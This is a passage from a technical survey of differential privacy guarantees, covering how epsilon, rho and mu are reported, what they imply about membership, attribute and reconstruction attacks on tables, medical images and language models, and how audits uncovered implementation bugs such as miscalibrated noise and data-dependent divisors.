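| English, production model | 0.641 | 1.13 | 12% |
| English, new system | 0.215 | 0.66 | 4.7% |

The relation doesn't automatically hold for other algorithms. Knowing only rho gives a looser limit than knowing the mu of a Gaussian mechanism with the same rho, sometimes much looser.

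### What 19.61 meant for the 2020 US Census

The US Census Bureau announced an epsilon of 19.61 for its 2020 redistricting data, the population counts that states use to draw electoral districts. The number caused alarm. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, calculated that it allows an attacker a true positive rate of 99.9999997% at 1% false positives, which is practically no protection.

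*Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) explains how the Bureau arrived at its published epsilon of 19.61. The Bureau had done its accounting in zCDP, with a rho of 2.56 for data on persons and 0.07 for housing units. It converted each rho to an epsilon separately at a delta of 10⁻¹⁰, which gave 17.14 and 2.47, and added the two in its press release. Adding the rhos before converting gives 17.44, the figure in the Bureau's own budget document, so the order of the arithmetic added more than two points to the published epsilon.

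Even 17.44 conveys almost nothing about attacks. Terada and colleagues therefore skip the conversion to a pair. They work out the highest true positive rate that the original guarantee allows at a chosen false positive rate, and then find the epsilon that would give the same limit if delta were zero. If the limit at a is p, this equivalent epsilon is the larger of ln(p/a) and ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)). For the Census they obtain:

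| False positive rate | Limit from rho alone | Equivalent epsilon | Gaussian estimate of the limit | Equivalent epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.8% | 4.25 | 48.7% | 3.89 |
| 5% | 94.7% | 2.94 | 74.2% | 2.70 |
| 10% | 96.2% | 3.18 | 84.4% | 2.13 |

The Gaussian estimate columns treat the Bureau's whole-number noise as ordinary Gaussian noise. Nobody has proved that this gives a true upper limit here, but it is probably close, because Kifer and colleagues simulated the noise a million times under each of two neighbouring datasets and got the same true positive rates to two decimal places.

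The reassessment shows that 19.61 was a bad summary, but it does not show that the protection was strong. An attacker who can tell apart at least half of the cases at a 1% false positive rate is doing well, although most real attackers would fall short of the limit.

The equivalent epsilon of 4.25 also applies only at a false positive rate of 1%. Under the Gaussian estimate, an attacker who tolerates one false positive in 10,000 can achieve a true positive rate of at most 7.7%, which is equivalent to an epsilon of about 6.6. The equivalent epsilon keeps rising at stricter false positive rates. Neither these figures nor the Census guarantee covers what the exact published totals reveal.

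### When conversion reverses the order

Conversion can also rank two algorithms incorrectly. Terada and colleagues compare Laplace and Gaussian noise with the same variance, added to the same count. At a 1% false positive rate, Laplace noise protects better, limiting an attacker's true positive rate to 2.7%, compared with 5.3% for Gaussian noise. At a 25% false positive rate, Gaussian noise protects better, with a limit of 51% compared with 63% for Laplace noise. The two trade-off curves cross, so neither algorithm is more private overall.

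Both common reporting formats hide this. As pairs, the Laplace algorithm has an epsilon of 1 with a delta of 0, and the Gaussian one has an epsilon of 4.49 with a delta of 10⁻¹⁰, so the Laplace algorithm appears more private everywhere. The apparent ranking reverses under mu, because the Laplace algorithm needs a mu of 1.03 and the Gaussian one needs only 0.71. Each format fits one kind of noise and overstates the leakage of the other.

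A reviewer comparing two DP-SGD models is less likely to run into this, because their curves tend to have similar shapes. It matters more when one claim is about a DP-SGD model and the other is about a table of statistics protected with Laplace noise.

### A better proof does not make a model more private

The calculation behind an epsilon matters as much as the format. Abadi and colleagues' accountant, for example, lowered epsilon without any change to the training. *That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can mislead. It responds to a study in which Bargav Jayaraman and David Evans trained models to the same epsilon under several methods of analysis. Attacks worked best on the models trained under the newest methods, which made those methods look dangerous.

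A tighter privacy analysis requires less noise to reach the same epsilon. Erlingsson and colleagues repeated part of an earlier study but grouped the results by noise instead of epsilon. At a noise multiplier of 1.06 and a delta of 10⁻⁵, their classifier of shopping records had an epsilon of 8,421 under basic composition, 37,722 under the advanced composition theorem and 10 under Rényi DP. An attack to identify training records found 7.8% of them at a 5% false positive rate, whichever analysis was used to calculate epsilon.

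If a company lowers its published epsilon from 10 to 5, a reviewer has to check whether it added noise or changed its privacy accountant. A company that keeps a target epsilon of 8 but moves to a tighter accountant can reduce the noise. This is worse for the people in the data, because their real protection falls while the published number stays the same. Recalculating the old and new claims with the same accountant shows either change.

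### Rival proposals for reporting

Gomez and colleagues want developers to report a single mu. They argue that a good format should be short, rank algorithms correctly and describe common algorithms accurately, and that only mu does all three for DP-SGD. Their procedure takes the trade-off curve from an accountant and finds the smallest mu whose curve never overstates the protection. The result is always a valid bound, so it avoids the main fault of earlier mu calculations, which relied on approximations for very long training runs and could understate the risk.

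They also measure the fit by regret, which is how far the real curve must move down and to the left before the mu curve lies on or above it everywhere. A regret below 0.01 means that mu overstates an attacker's greatest advantage (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) by at most two percentage points. This tolerance is coarse at very low false positive rates, where the true positive rate itself may be under 2%, but any error understates the protection.

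In the main example, an image classifier with a published epsilon of 8 at a delta of 10⁻⁵ has a mu of 1.57 and a regret of about 0.001. At a false positive rate of 10%, the mu limits an attacker's true positive rate to 61%, while the epsilon and delta alone would allow 99.95%.

They expect a good fit whenever the noise multiplier is at least 2 and training runs for at least 400 steps. VaultGemma's multiplier of 0.614 is too low for this rule to apply. A plain Gaussian mechanism with VaultGemma's epsilon and delta would have a mu of about 0.33, which limits true positives to 2.3% at 1% false positives, compared with 7.4% from epsilon alone. Checking whether VaultGemma comes close to that limit requires running a privacy accountant on its settings. A reader cannot get a safe mu from a published epsilon and delta without knowing the algorithm, because some algorithms that satisfy them have no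 finite mu.

Mu also has a practical drawback, because existing guidelines set limits in epsilon. In *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Kulynych and Honkela (2026) convert epsilon to mu by finding the mu that gives the same attack success as a given epsilon with a delta of zero. For an epsilon of 1, that mu is 0.40 at a false positive rate of 1% and 0.23 at a rate of one in 100,000. As a cautious general rule, they suggest dividing epsilon by five to get mu, or by three where very unlikely events don't matter.

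The equivalent epsilon of Terada and colleagues keeps the familiar scale and works for any algorithm with calculable limits on attack success. Its weakness is that someone must choose the false positive rate. They reply that this choice, unlike delta, describes an actual attack, and they suggest publishing a range. For the Census this would be "2.93 to 4.25, for false positive rates from 1% to 10%". A developer could still pick a flattering range, but readers would see which attacks it leaves out.

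Publishing the whole curve avoids nearly all of these losses and shows when two curves cross. It also lets others combine the guarantee with later releases more tightly than they could by adding up (ε, δ) pairs. But NIST's guidance notes that functions are harder to interpret and compare than single numbers, and a hospital board or regulator would still need someone to pick out the points that matter.

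Developers, guidelines and software already use the usual pair of epsilon and delta, and it covers algorithms with no known mu. If everyone used the same delta, it would also rank Gaussian mechanisms correctly, because epsilon rises with mu. Gomez and colleagues keep the pair as a fallback, alongside the tightest other guarantee available.

For models trained with DP-SGD, mu with its regret seems the best headline number, and auditors can report their attack results on the same scale. An equivalent epsilon is more useful where a rule already sets a limit in epsilon. Either way, developers should also publish the noise multiplier, sampling probability, number of steps and accountant. With these, a reviewer can calculate the guarantee in any of the four formats and recalculate it when a better accountant appears.

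## How much protection the same epsilon gives in different kinds of data

Two developers can protect the same unit, publish the same trade-off curve and still expose people to different risks, partly because some secrets are easier to guess than others. A diagnosis may have two possible values, a phone number has billions, and a chest X-ray has too many to list. The guarantee also sets only an upper limit on leakage, so models with the same guarantee can leak very different amounts.

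### What the attacker could already guess

Suppose an attacker knows every record in a hospital's dataset except one patient's diagnosis. Before seeing the model, the attacker believes with probability p that the patient has the disease, so the odds are p/(1 − p). Seeing the model multiplies these odds by a ratio: the probability of getting this model if the patient has the disease, divided by the probability if the patient does not. When delta is zero and the neighbour rule is replacement, that ratio is at most e^ε. This limits the attacker's final belief:

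final odds ≤ e^ε · starting odds

final probability ≤ p / (p + (1 − p) · e^(−ε))

*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) proves the same limit for beliefs about membership and a matching limit on how far a belief can fall. It also proves the converse, that an algorithm that respects both limits for every dataset, person and starting belief satisfies pure DP (DP with a delta of zero).

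| Secret | Starting guess | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 2 | Limit at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no diagnosis, nothing else known | 50% | 73% | 88% | 99.97% |
| Disease that affects one person in 100 | 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 96.8% |
| Last four digits of a phone number | 0.01% | 0.027% | 0.074% | 23% |
| Random six-digit code | 0.0001% | 0.00027% | 0.00074% | 0.3% |

At epsilon 8, the attacker's odds can rise by a factor of 2,981 in every row. That increase would make the attacker nearly certain of the diagnosis but still very unlikely to know the six-digit code.

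The same epsilon tends to protect less in a table than in text, because tables contain many fields with few possible values and text contains more long strings. But the kind of data is only a rough guide. An email can also contain a yes/no secret, such as whether someone is ill. What the attacker knows matters too. An attacker has a one in ten billion chance of guessing a random ten-digit phone number, and an epsilon of 8 keeps that chance below one in three million. An attacker who knows the first six digits, perhaps because a company's employees share them, has only four left to guess, and the chance of guessing correctly can reach 23% at the same epsilon.

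For locations, the protection depends on how precise the attacker's guess needs to be. Laud and Pankova (2019), in *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing*, count a guess of a continuous value as correct if it is close enough. Suppose a person's home is equally likely to be anywhere in a city of 100 square kilometres. The attacker's chance of guessing it to within one kilometre starts at about 3%, and an epsilon of 8 for that person's location allows it to rise to up to 99%. The chance of guessing it to within 100 metres starts at about 0.03% and can rise to at most 48%.

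The starting odds of membership depend on which group the attacker picks targets from. Pilgram and colleagues simulated attacks on synthetic data made from the records of 1,000 young people with HIV in Ottawa. If the attacker picks targets from the city's 2,172 young people with HIV, 46% of them are in the data, but the attacker already knows their diagnosis and learns only that they took part. If the attacker picks from all 322,835 young people in the city, only 0.3% are in the data, but membership reveals the diagnosis. The attacker's claims of membership were much less accurate in the second case. Under the odds rule, an epsilon of 2 would limit the attacker's confidence to 86% in the first case and 2.2% in the second.

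Kazan and colleagues show that an attacker's belief can rise the most, in percentage points, when it starts at 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)), which is below 50%. At epsilon 1, the belief can rise from 38% to 62%. At epsilon 8, it can rise from 1.8% to 98.2%, so the worst case is a fairly uncommon condition that the attacker has little reason to suspect.

People disagree about whether a large relative rise matters when the final probability is small. Kazan and colleagues quote critics who consider relative risk an inappropriate measure because a person may not mind a large relative increase if disclosure remains unlikely. The panel of Pilgram and colleagues took a similar view of attribute disclosure in synthetic data, judging a rise over the baseline unacceptable only if the attacker's absolute accuracy is also too high. By that standard, an epsilon of 8 is enough to protect the six-digit code but gives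 the diagnosis no useful protection.

### Delta and Gaussian noise

Private training almost always has a positive delta, which means the odds rule can fail. Kazan and colleagues give the example of a manager who thinks there is a 50% chance that an employee answered "no" when asked about feeling supported. With an epsilon of 0.1 and a delta of zero, the manager would be between 48% and 52% sure after seeing noisy survey totals. With a delta of 10⁻⁷, their result guarantees this range only with a probability of at least 99%. The chance of failure could therefore be as high as 1%, which is 100,000 times delta.

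Gaussian noise puts no finite limit on the relative rise. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (de Fondeville, 2026) measures this rise as the highest true positive rate possible at a given false positive rate, divided by that false positive rate. For a Gaussian mechanism with a mu of 1, the ratio is about 9 at a false positive rate of 1%, 33 at one in 10,000 and 87 at one in a million. The attacker's confidence can approach certainty but never reach it, which de Fondeville calls a graceful failure. Such extreme cases are also rare. At a false positive rate of one in a million, the attacker would detect fewer than one in 10,000 of the people in the data.

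### One limit for several attacks

Attackers may want to infer one attribute, reconstruct a whole record or find a description that fits only one person. Borja Balle, Giovanni Cherubin and Jamie Hayes gave a general definition of reconstruction attacks in 2022 and limited their success using Rényi DP. Hayes, Balle and Saeed Mahloujifar later estimated tighter limits for DP-SGD by simulation. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, proved a single limit for all three attacks, using only the trade-off curve f:

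highest success rate = 1 − f(b)

Here b is the baseline, the best success rate an attacker could achieve without the model. The proof starts with a model trained without the target's record. This model contains nothing new about the record, so no attack on it can succeed more often than b. Adding the record can make an attack more likely to succeed, but the trade-off curve f limits the increase. If an event has probability b without the record, its probability with the record is at most 1 − f(b). The attacker does not know the record in advance, so the proof then averages over all the records it could be. Because the curve is convex, the average success rate is also at most 1 − f(b).

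The formula is the same as for membership, with the baseline in place of the false positive rate. Gomez and colleagues' image classifier, for example, has an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 10⁻⁵ and a mu of 1.57. Its limits are:

| Baseline | Limit from epsilon and delta | Limit from mu |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.98% | 94% |
| 1% | 99.97% | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 1.6% |
| 1 in a million | 0.3% | 0.07% |

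The odds rule gives somewhat lower figures than the middle column, such as 23% instead of 30%, but it requires a delta of zero and the replacement rule. Kulynych and colleagues' limit also holds for adding or removing a record.

Their method also gives a stronger guarantee for the state-level data of the 2020 US Census, which have an epsilon of 10.6 at a delta of 10⁻¹⁰. At the worst possible baseline, those values alone allow an attacker to beat the baseline by more than 99 percentage points. The earlier method based on Rényi DP lowers this limit to 73 points, and theirs lowers it to 52. A Gaussian curve with a maximum of 52 points has a mu of about 1.41, and would limit an attacker whose baseline chance of success is one in 10,000 to about 1%.

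A developer who chooses the noise level based on attack risk can add about 20% less noise under the new limit. When Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify text sentiment and allowed reconstruction success to rise by at most 15 percentage points, accuracy increased from 52% to 70%. Whenever a tighter analysis lets developers add less noise, as it does here, people's actual protection falls.

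Someone still has to choose the baseline, which is how well an attacker could guess without the model. Kulynych and colleagues describe two attackers who want to learn a patient's HIV status from a model trained on medical records. A "marketer" targets nobody in particular and starts from the prevalence of HIV in the population. A "journalist" first looks up a particular patient's demographics and so starts with a better guess. A developer who reports only the marketer's risk could make a model look safer than it is, which Kulynych and colleagues warn could lead to "privacy theater".

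De Fondeville advises against restricting the attacker's starting beliefs, because new outside information may appear after the release. Reporting the largest possible rise across all baselines, as in the Census figures, avoids that restriction. This is safer, but it gives a random code in an email the same score as a diagnosis in a table. Reporting the largest rise together with the limits for a few named secrets would avoid both problems.

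### Medical images at an epsilon of one billion

An attacker without any help has practically no chance of guessing a whole medical scan. In *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023) tested how much noise it takes to prevent reconstruction. They trained models on three datasets and considered three attackers. The strongest already has the image and only needs to match it to the model. A slightly weaker one has an algorithm that either reconstructs an image perfectly or fails, and must decide which has happened. The third, which they call realistic, controls the server in a federated learning project, where hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data. This attacker can choose the model and its settings but knows nothing about what the images show.

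For the first two attackers they calculated upper limits, and for the third they ran an attack. At epsilon 8 they obtained:

| Dataset | Size | Limit, strongest attacker | Limit, slightly weaker attacker | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet (CT, MRI and ultrasound) | 1.3 million images | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 10,015 images | 1.22% | 0.04% | 0% |
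| MSD Liver (CT) | 131 scans | 17.96% | 3.68% | 0% |

For the strongest attacker, the limit is about 450 times higher for the liver scans than for RadImageNet, although all three datasets contain medical images and the epsilon is the same. Different baselines probably explain much of the gap. A random guess picks the right scan out of 131 0.8% of the time, but picks the right image out of 1.3 million less than once in a million tries. The results at epsilon 1 fit this explanation. Under the odds rule, a chance of one in 131 would rise to about 2%, and the calculated limit for the liver scans is 1.66%.

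The attack still failed at an epsilon of 10⁹ on the two smaller datasets and 10¹² on RadImageNet, although both theoretical limits are 100% at those values. Without noise, it recovered every image. Epsilons this large reduce accuracy little or not at all, whereas an epsilon of 8 can ruin a model trained on little data. The liver model's score for outlining tumours, where 100% is perfect, was 28% without privacy and 3% at an epsilon of 8. The published version, *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (2024), concludes that training on sensitive data without any DP is negligent.

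An epsilon of a billion can still hide an image because clipping limits the length of the whole gradient, while DP-SGD adds noise to every value in it. In the simplest version of such an attack, the server sets up the model so that the clipped gradient is the image scaled down to length C. DP-SGD then adds noise with standard deviation σC to each value. For the skin images at an epsilon of 10⁹, σ was 0.02. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so a typical value after scaling is about 0.0026C. The noise is nearly eight times larger, which makes the picture unreadable.

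An attacker who already has the image can instead test how closely the whole noisy gradient lines up with it. This test combines all 150,000 values into a single number, to which the image contributes C and the noise contributes a standard deviation of about 0.02C. The image therefore shifts the result by 50 standard deviations, so the attacker can be certain that it was used. An epsilon that prevents an attacker who knows nothing about the image from reconstructing it can thus give no protection against membership inference.

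Real attackers fall between these extremes, because they know roughly what a skin lesion or a face looks like. *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up partly by the same researchers, gives the attacker this knowledge through a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise step by step. The attack finds the generator step that matches the amount of noise in the gradient, then runs the generator from that step to clean up the image.

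Prior knowledge of this kind strongly affected reconstruction, and the existing theoretical limits did not describe the risk well. At some noise levels, the reconstruction lost the details of the original but still revealed general characteristics of the person. Schwethelm and colleagues note that simple countermeasures would often stop an attacker from manipulating the model in this way.

Ziller and colleagues themselves warn against using arbitrarily high epsilons, since a future attack may come closer to the theoretical limits. They calculated epsilon per image, although some RadImageNet patients contributed several images. They tested only whether an attacker could recover the image, not whether an attacker could infer the diagnosis, which has far fewer possible values than an image.

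### Language models under the same epsilon

Language models trained on the same data with the same epsilon can leak different amounts when asked the same questions. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 models mentioned earlier, some of which named over 80% of the authors' genres at epsilon 8 while others named almost none. They also fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2 on 33,508 Enron emails. They used epsilons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and tried 15 to 23 combinations of batch size, number of steps and learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) for each GPT-2 model. For Llama 2, they tried 60 combinations, or 75 on the largest version of the author data.

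A model that learns nothing also leaks nothing, so they kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best model's improvement on the task. They then looked for 13 strings from the emails, such as signatures with phone numbers, and the genres of 52 invented authors. Models trained without privacy had memorised all of these secrets. Hu and colleagues used three measures of leakage:

- The adversarial compression ratio divides the length of a secret by the length of the shortest prompt they could find that makes the model output it exactly. A high ratio means that a short prompt is enough to bring out a long secret.
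- The verbatim memorisation ratio is the share of ten attempts in which the model, given the beginning of a secret, completes it exactly.
- The attribute inference ratio is the share of authors whose genre appears in at least one of ten answers to a question such as "What genre does this author write in?"

Differences between models grew with epsilon, model size and the number of times a secret appeared. They were also larger when training updated all of a model's weights instead of a small set of added weights. Random seeds had much less effect than the settings.

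A regression showed which settings mattered most. The coefficients give the change in the leakage score for each unit increase in the logarithm of a setting:

| Setting | GPT-2 small on emails, ε = 4 | Llama 2 on author profiles, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.13 | 0.029 |
| Number of steps | 0.37 | 0.048 |
| Learning rate | 0.51 | 0.068 |

The columns use different leakage measures (the compression ratio for the emails and the attribute inference ratio for the profiles), so the numbers are comparable only within a column. In both columns, a higher learning rate was associated with the largest increase in leakage. For the same total computation, training with large batches and few steps leaked less than training with small batches and many steps.

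This is a problem for developers, who usually fix epsilon and then choose the settings that give the most accurate model. Larger batches, more steps and higher learning rates often improve accuracy, but Hu and colleagues found that they also increased leakage. They used their findings to develop rules for choosing among models that are accurate enough, and these rules picked models with less leakage than the most accurate one.

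The learning rate had the largest effect even though it is not used to calculate epsilon. Privacy accountants calculate epsilon for an attacker who sees every noisy gradient, but users of a language model see only the final model's output. The final model may therefore be more private than its epsilon indicates, by an amount that depends on the settings. Hu and colleagues tested this by auditing the models. The audited epsilons varied but had almost no correlation with leakage (−0.13). The audit may have been too weak to detect the true differences.

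They also suggest that the models' trade-off curves differ. Training runs with 150, 500 and 2,000 steps can all have an epsilon of 4 at a delta of 10⁻⁶ but different epsilons at every other delta. This could explain part of the effect of the number of steps, but not the effect of the learning rate.

### Whether epsilon can certify a model

Hu and colleagues correctly distinguish DP-SGD from simpler algorithms that add noise once. With the simpler algorithms, a smaller epsilon always means more noise and less risk, so a regulator who tests one at some epsilon and finds the leakage acceptable can accept any smaller epsilon too. With DP-SGD, the regulator might happen to test a model with safe settings, approve its epsilon, and later find that another model with a smaller epsilon leaks far more.

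It does not show that any model leaked more than its guarantee allows. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 already named the right genre for 13.5% of the authors under the lenient ten-answer test. For a secret that can already be guessed this often, an epsilon of 8 permits almost any success rate, even if the secret appears in only one record. A model that reveals 80% of the genres is well within that limit, as is one that reveals almost none.

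The secrets also appeared in more than one record. An author's genre appeared in an average of 3.65 original records, or about 15 after paraphrasing expanded the data fourfold. With an epsilon of 8 for a single record, the group bound for 15 records is an epsilon of 120. In the emails, the rarest secret appeared 24 times and one signature appeared 925 times. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only single records, but argue that this matters less because they study variation between models, not whether a particular epsilon protects enough. They also point out that emails are hard to divide by person, since one email may quote several others.

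One of their comparisons supports the view that repetition matters. They doubled the author data in two ways, by paraphrasing every record and by adding 200 new authors. Leakage varied less between models with the new authors than with the paraphrases. Adding authors left each secret in the same number of records but made it a smaller share of the data.

The finding is still relevant because real emails and medical notes repeat secrets too, but the experiments are weak evidence of how well epsilon protects a secret that appears once. For such a secret, epsilon can certify a limit without any leakage test. Suppose a regulator wants an attacker to have at most a 1% chance of guessing a random four-digit code that appears in one record. A random guess has a one in 10,000 chance of being right, so the chance can rise by a factor of 100. If delta is negligible, every correctly trained model with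 an epsilon of at most ln(100), or about 4.6, meets this limit, whatever its batch size or learning rate.

Hu and colleagues accept that a theoretical upper bound could be used in this way, but say such bounds are generally unavailable for measures like the compression ratio. Kulynych and colleagues' formula covers attribute inference, as long as someone can state the baseline and count the records that contain the secret. Both can be done for a random code in a table, but neither can be done for a rumour about someone's health that is spread across many emails in different words.

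### Whether a large epsilon has a meaning

One view is that a privacy guarantee should not depend on the data, so that it holds for every dataset, including the most vulnerable, and, as de Fondeville recommends, against attackers with any outside information. On this view, the variation in Hu and colleagues' results is not a defect. Some models leak less than the guarantee allows, but a developer should not promise people that extra protection.

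The synthetic-data panel of Pilgram and colleagues recommends against using epsilon to report disclosure risk unless it is close to zero. The panel argues that a larger epsilon can mean different things for different statistical analyses and different ways of adding noise. It therefore wants developers to test private synthetic data with the same attacks they would use on data generated without DP.

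Two of the 13 panellists were unsure about this recommendation, and the comments suggested asking for a "small" epsilon instead of one "close to 0". But researchers do not agree on what counts as small. Pilgram and colleagues list studies that use or accept values of 0.1, 1, 3, 4 and 10.

The panel is right that an epsilon of 8 has no single meaning across secrets, but even a large epsilon sets a definite limit for each baseline. The panel's scepticism fits the tables it considered, which are full of yes/no fields and short lists, for which an epsilon of 8 rules out very little. The same epsilon gives strong protection to a long random string that appears once in a text corpus. Leakage tests are useful in both cases, but they can't replace the limit, because they cover only the attacks that someone thought to try.

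### Comparing text, images and tables

The results of Ziller and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues don't show whether text models leak more than image models at the same epsilon. Ziller and colleagues counted an image as leaked if the reconstruction was at least 80% similar to the original, while Hu and colleagues counted correct genres and completed signatures. The image attacker could manipulate training but knew nothing about the pictures. The text attacker could only prompt a finished model but knew what to ask. The images were mostly separate records, and the text secrets were repeated. Any of these differences could outweigh the effect of the data itself.

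The review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* lists how well models performed on tables, scans, sensor readings and other medical data at several epsilons. In one study of tabular data, the AUC (a measure of accuracy for which 50% is chance) fell from about 98% without privacy to 92% at epsilon 10 and 70% at epsilon 1. In a study of chest CT scans, accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 97.4% at epsilon 8. The listed results don't measure how much the models leaked, so they don't show which of these two studies' models exposed its patients more.

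A fair comparison would use secrets with the same baseline in each kind of data. A researcher could put a random four-digit code in a single record of each dataset, in one field of a table, one sentence of a text corpus or one corner of an image. The models would need the same trade-off curve, not just the same epsilon, and the attacker would need the same access to each model. The researcher would also need several runs with different settings, because Hu and colleagues found large differences within a single dataset.

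Risk can also vary between people in the same dataset. The guarantee sets the same limit for everyone, but DP-SGD shortens only gradients longer than the clipping threshold C. A typical record that the model already predicts well may have a much shorter gradient, so it shifts the weights less than the guarantee allows. An unusual record is more likely to shift them by the full amount allowed. The average risk across all patients can therefore hide a much higher risk for someone with a rare condition.

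The panel of Pilgram and colleagues recommends first calculating the risk for every record and advises auditors against testing only those that look unusual. Which records are most exposed depends on the dataset and the attack, so a record that looks ordinary may be the most vulnerable.

Small groups can also lose the most accuracy. Ziller and colleagues note that limiting each record's influence makes it harder for a model to learn classes with few examples. A hospital may then want to raise epsilon so that the model works for patients with a rare disease. That would raise the limit on privacy loss for everyone in the data, and those patients may be the ones whose privacy loss comes closest to the limit.

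## Checking that the training run matches its privacy proof

A privacy accountant cannot detect errors in the training program, but an inspector with the code, configuration and logs can find many of them.

The inspector first enters the settings, stated delta and neighbour rule into a separate privacy accountant and checks whether it gives the claimed epsilon. Next, the inspector traces one record through the code, from the raw file to the weight update, looking for any effect it has other than through its clipped gradient. This takes longer, but small tests help. For example, with the noise switched off, adding a record to a batch should never change the sum of gradients by more than the clipping threshold C. The inspector then compares the logs with the configuration file, since the program may have run with different settings.

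### Clipping and noise scale

The proof requires the program to clip each example's gradient separately. Ordinary training software computes one gradient for the whole batch, so a programmer can easily clip the batch average by mistake, and one unusual record can then reverse the average's direction. Batch normalisation, a common component of image models, causes a failure that is harder to notice. It rescales each image's values using the other images in the batch, so one record changes every gradient in its batch, and clipping each gradient no longer keeps that record's total effect within the clipping limit C.

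The total noise must have a standard deviation of σC. Programmers can get this wrong with gradient accumulation, which splits a large batch into parts that fit in memory and then combines the results. VaultGemma's program used 64 parts and added independent noise to each. Because the variances of independent noise add up, each part of the sum needs noise with a standard deviation of σC/8, where 8 is the square root of 64. Dividing by 64 instead would give the total noise an eighth of its intended standard deviation. One sequence could then have shifted VaultGemma's sum by 13 standard deviations instead of 1.6. *VaultGemma* describes the noise as properly calibrated, but an outsider would need the code to confirm this.

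### How an audit refuted an epsilon of 0.21

In 2022, Timothy Stevens and colleagues released Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD that clips signals inside each layer of the network. Their model reached 98.9% accuracy on the MNIST handwritten digits at an epsilon of 0.21 and a delta of 10⁻⁵, far better than earlier methods. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues tested the privacy claim with the published code in *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022).

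The auditors looked for an image whose presence in the training data would be easy to detect. They took 25 test images, gave them wrong labels and a checkerboard pattern in the corner, and trained 1,000 models with each. They picked the most detectable image and used another 2,000 models to choose an error cutoff of 2.64. If a model's error on the image was below the cutoff, they would guess that the image was in its training data. They then discarded all these models because reusing them would have biased the result.

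For the actual test, they trained 100,000 models on the 60,000 MNIST images and another 100,000 on the same images plus the chosen one. The rule returned "yes" for 174 models trained without the image and 4,922 trained with it. If the claim were true, a rule with 174 false positives could have only about 216 true positives. Even with a generous allowance for chance, the true epsilon had to be above 2.79.

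The cause was in the code, which averaged the error over a batch of 4,096 images. Each image's gradient was therefore already 4,096 times smaller when the program clipped it to at most 0.01 in each layer. The programmers treated 0.01 as the limit on full-sized gradients and divided it by 4,096 when setting the noise. As a result, one image could shift a layer's gradient by up to 0.01, but the noise was scaled to hide a shift of 0.0000024.

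A one-line test would have caught this error. If each of B examples can contribute at most s, the batch gradient can't be longer than B × s, but the program's gradients exceeded that limit. Stevens and colleagues acknowledged the error and began correcting the noise, which made the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two other private training programs with very similar mistakes.

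The audit greatly understated the problem. The program had a target rho of 10⁻⁵ per step, but rho grows with the square of the error in the noise, so the actual noise gives a rho of about 168 for a single step, which is too large to provide a useful guarantee. The audit revealed that there was an error, and reading the code showed its size. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that a much smaller audit, using 1,000 models and about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject 0.21 with 99% confidence.

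### Dividing by a number that depends on the data

After adding noise, DP-SGD divides by the expected batch size. If that size is a fixed public number, the division is post-processing and doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. But Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) found in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* that Opacus, Meta's library for private training, calculates it from the number of records in the dataset. That number is private under the add/remove rule. Someone had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier, but it remained unpatched.

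With N records, adding one changes the scale of the noise by about 1/N. One noisy value reveals almost nothing about this, but a model has many parameters and an attacker can combine them all. The scale of m normal values can be estimated to within about 1/√(2m) of its true value, so for a model with n parameters and T training steps, an attacker who can subtract everything except the noise gets roughly

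μ ≈ √(2nT) / N

For 1,000 patients and a million parameters, a single step gives a mu of 1.4. For VaultGemma's billions of sequences, mu would be about 0.001. VaultGemma's zero-out rule also removes the problem entirely, because blanking a record leaves N unchanged.

*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the leak grows with the number of parameters. In one of its calculations, an attacker who detects half of the members has a false positive rate below 20%, while the standard proof implies a rate above 40%. Its audits of four published methods, on small datasets, found more leakage in a single step than that proof allows. The paper attributes this to the proof leaving out the division. The developer can remedy the problem by fixing the divisor in advance.

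The version of the library matters too. According to Wang and colleagues, Opacus 0.13 divided by the actual size of each batch, which is worse because a batch is much smaller than the dataset. Versions 1.5 and later round the expected batch size down to a whole number. Adding a record usually leaves the rounded size unchanged but occasionally raises it by one, which changes the noise by far more than 1/N.

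### Shuffled batches with Poisson accounting

The usual accounting assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record enters each batch independently with a fixed probability. Most training software instead shuffles the dataset, cuts it into batches of equal size and goes through them in order. The mismatch goes back to the first DP-SGD paper, in which Abadi and colleagues wrote that they shuffled for efficiency but assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis", and many developers have done the same since.

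*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) calculates how wrong the resulting epsilon can be. For one pass through the data in 10,000 steps, with a noise multiplier of 0.5 and a delta of 10⁻⁶, Poisson accounting gives an epsilon below 1.96, but the true epsilon with shuffling is above 10.99, almost the same as without shuffling.

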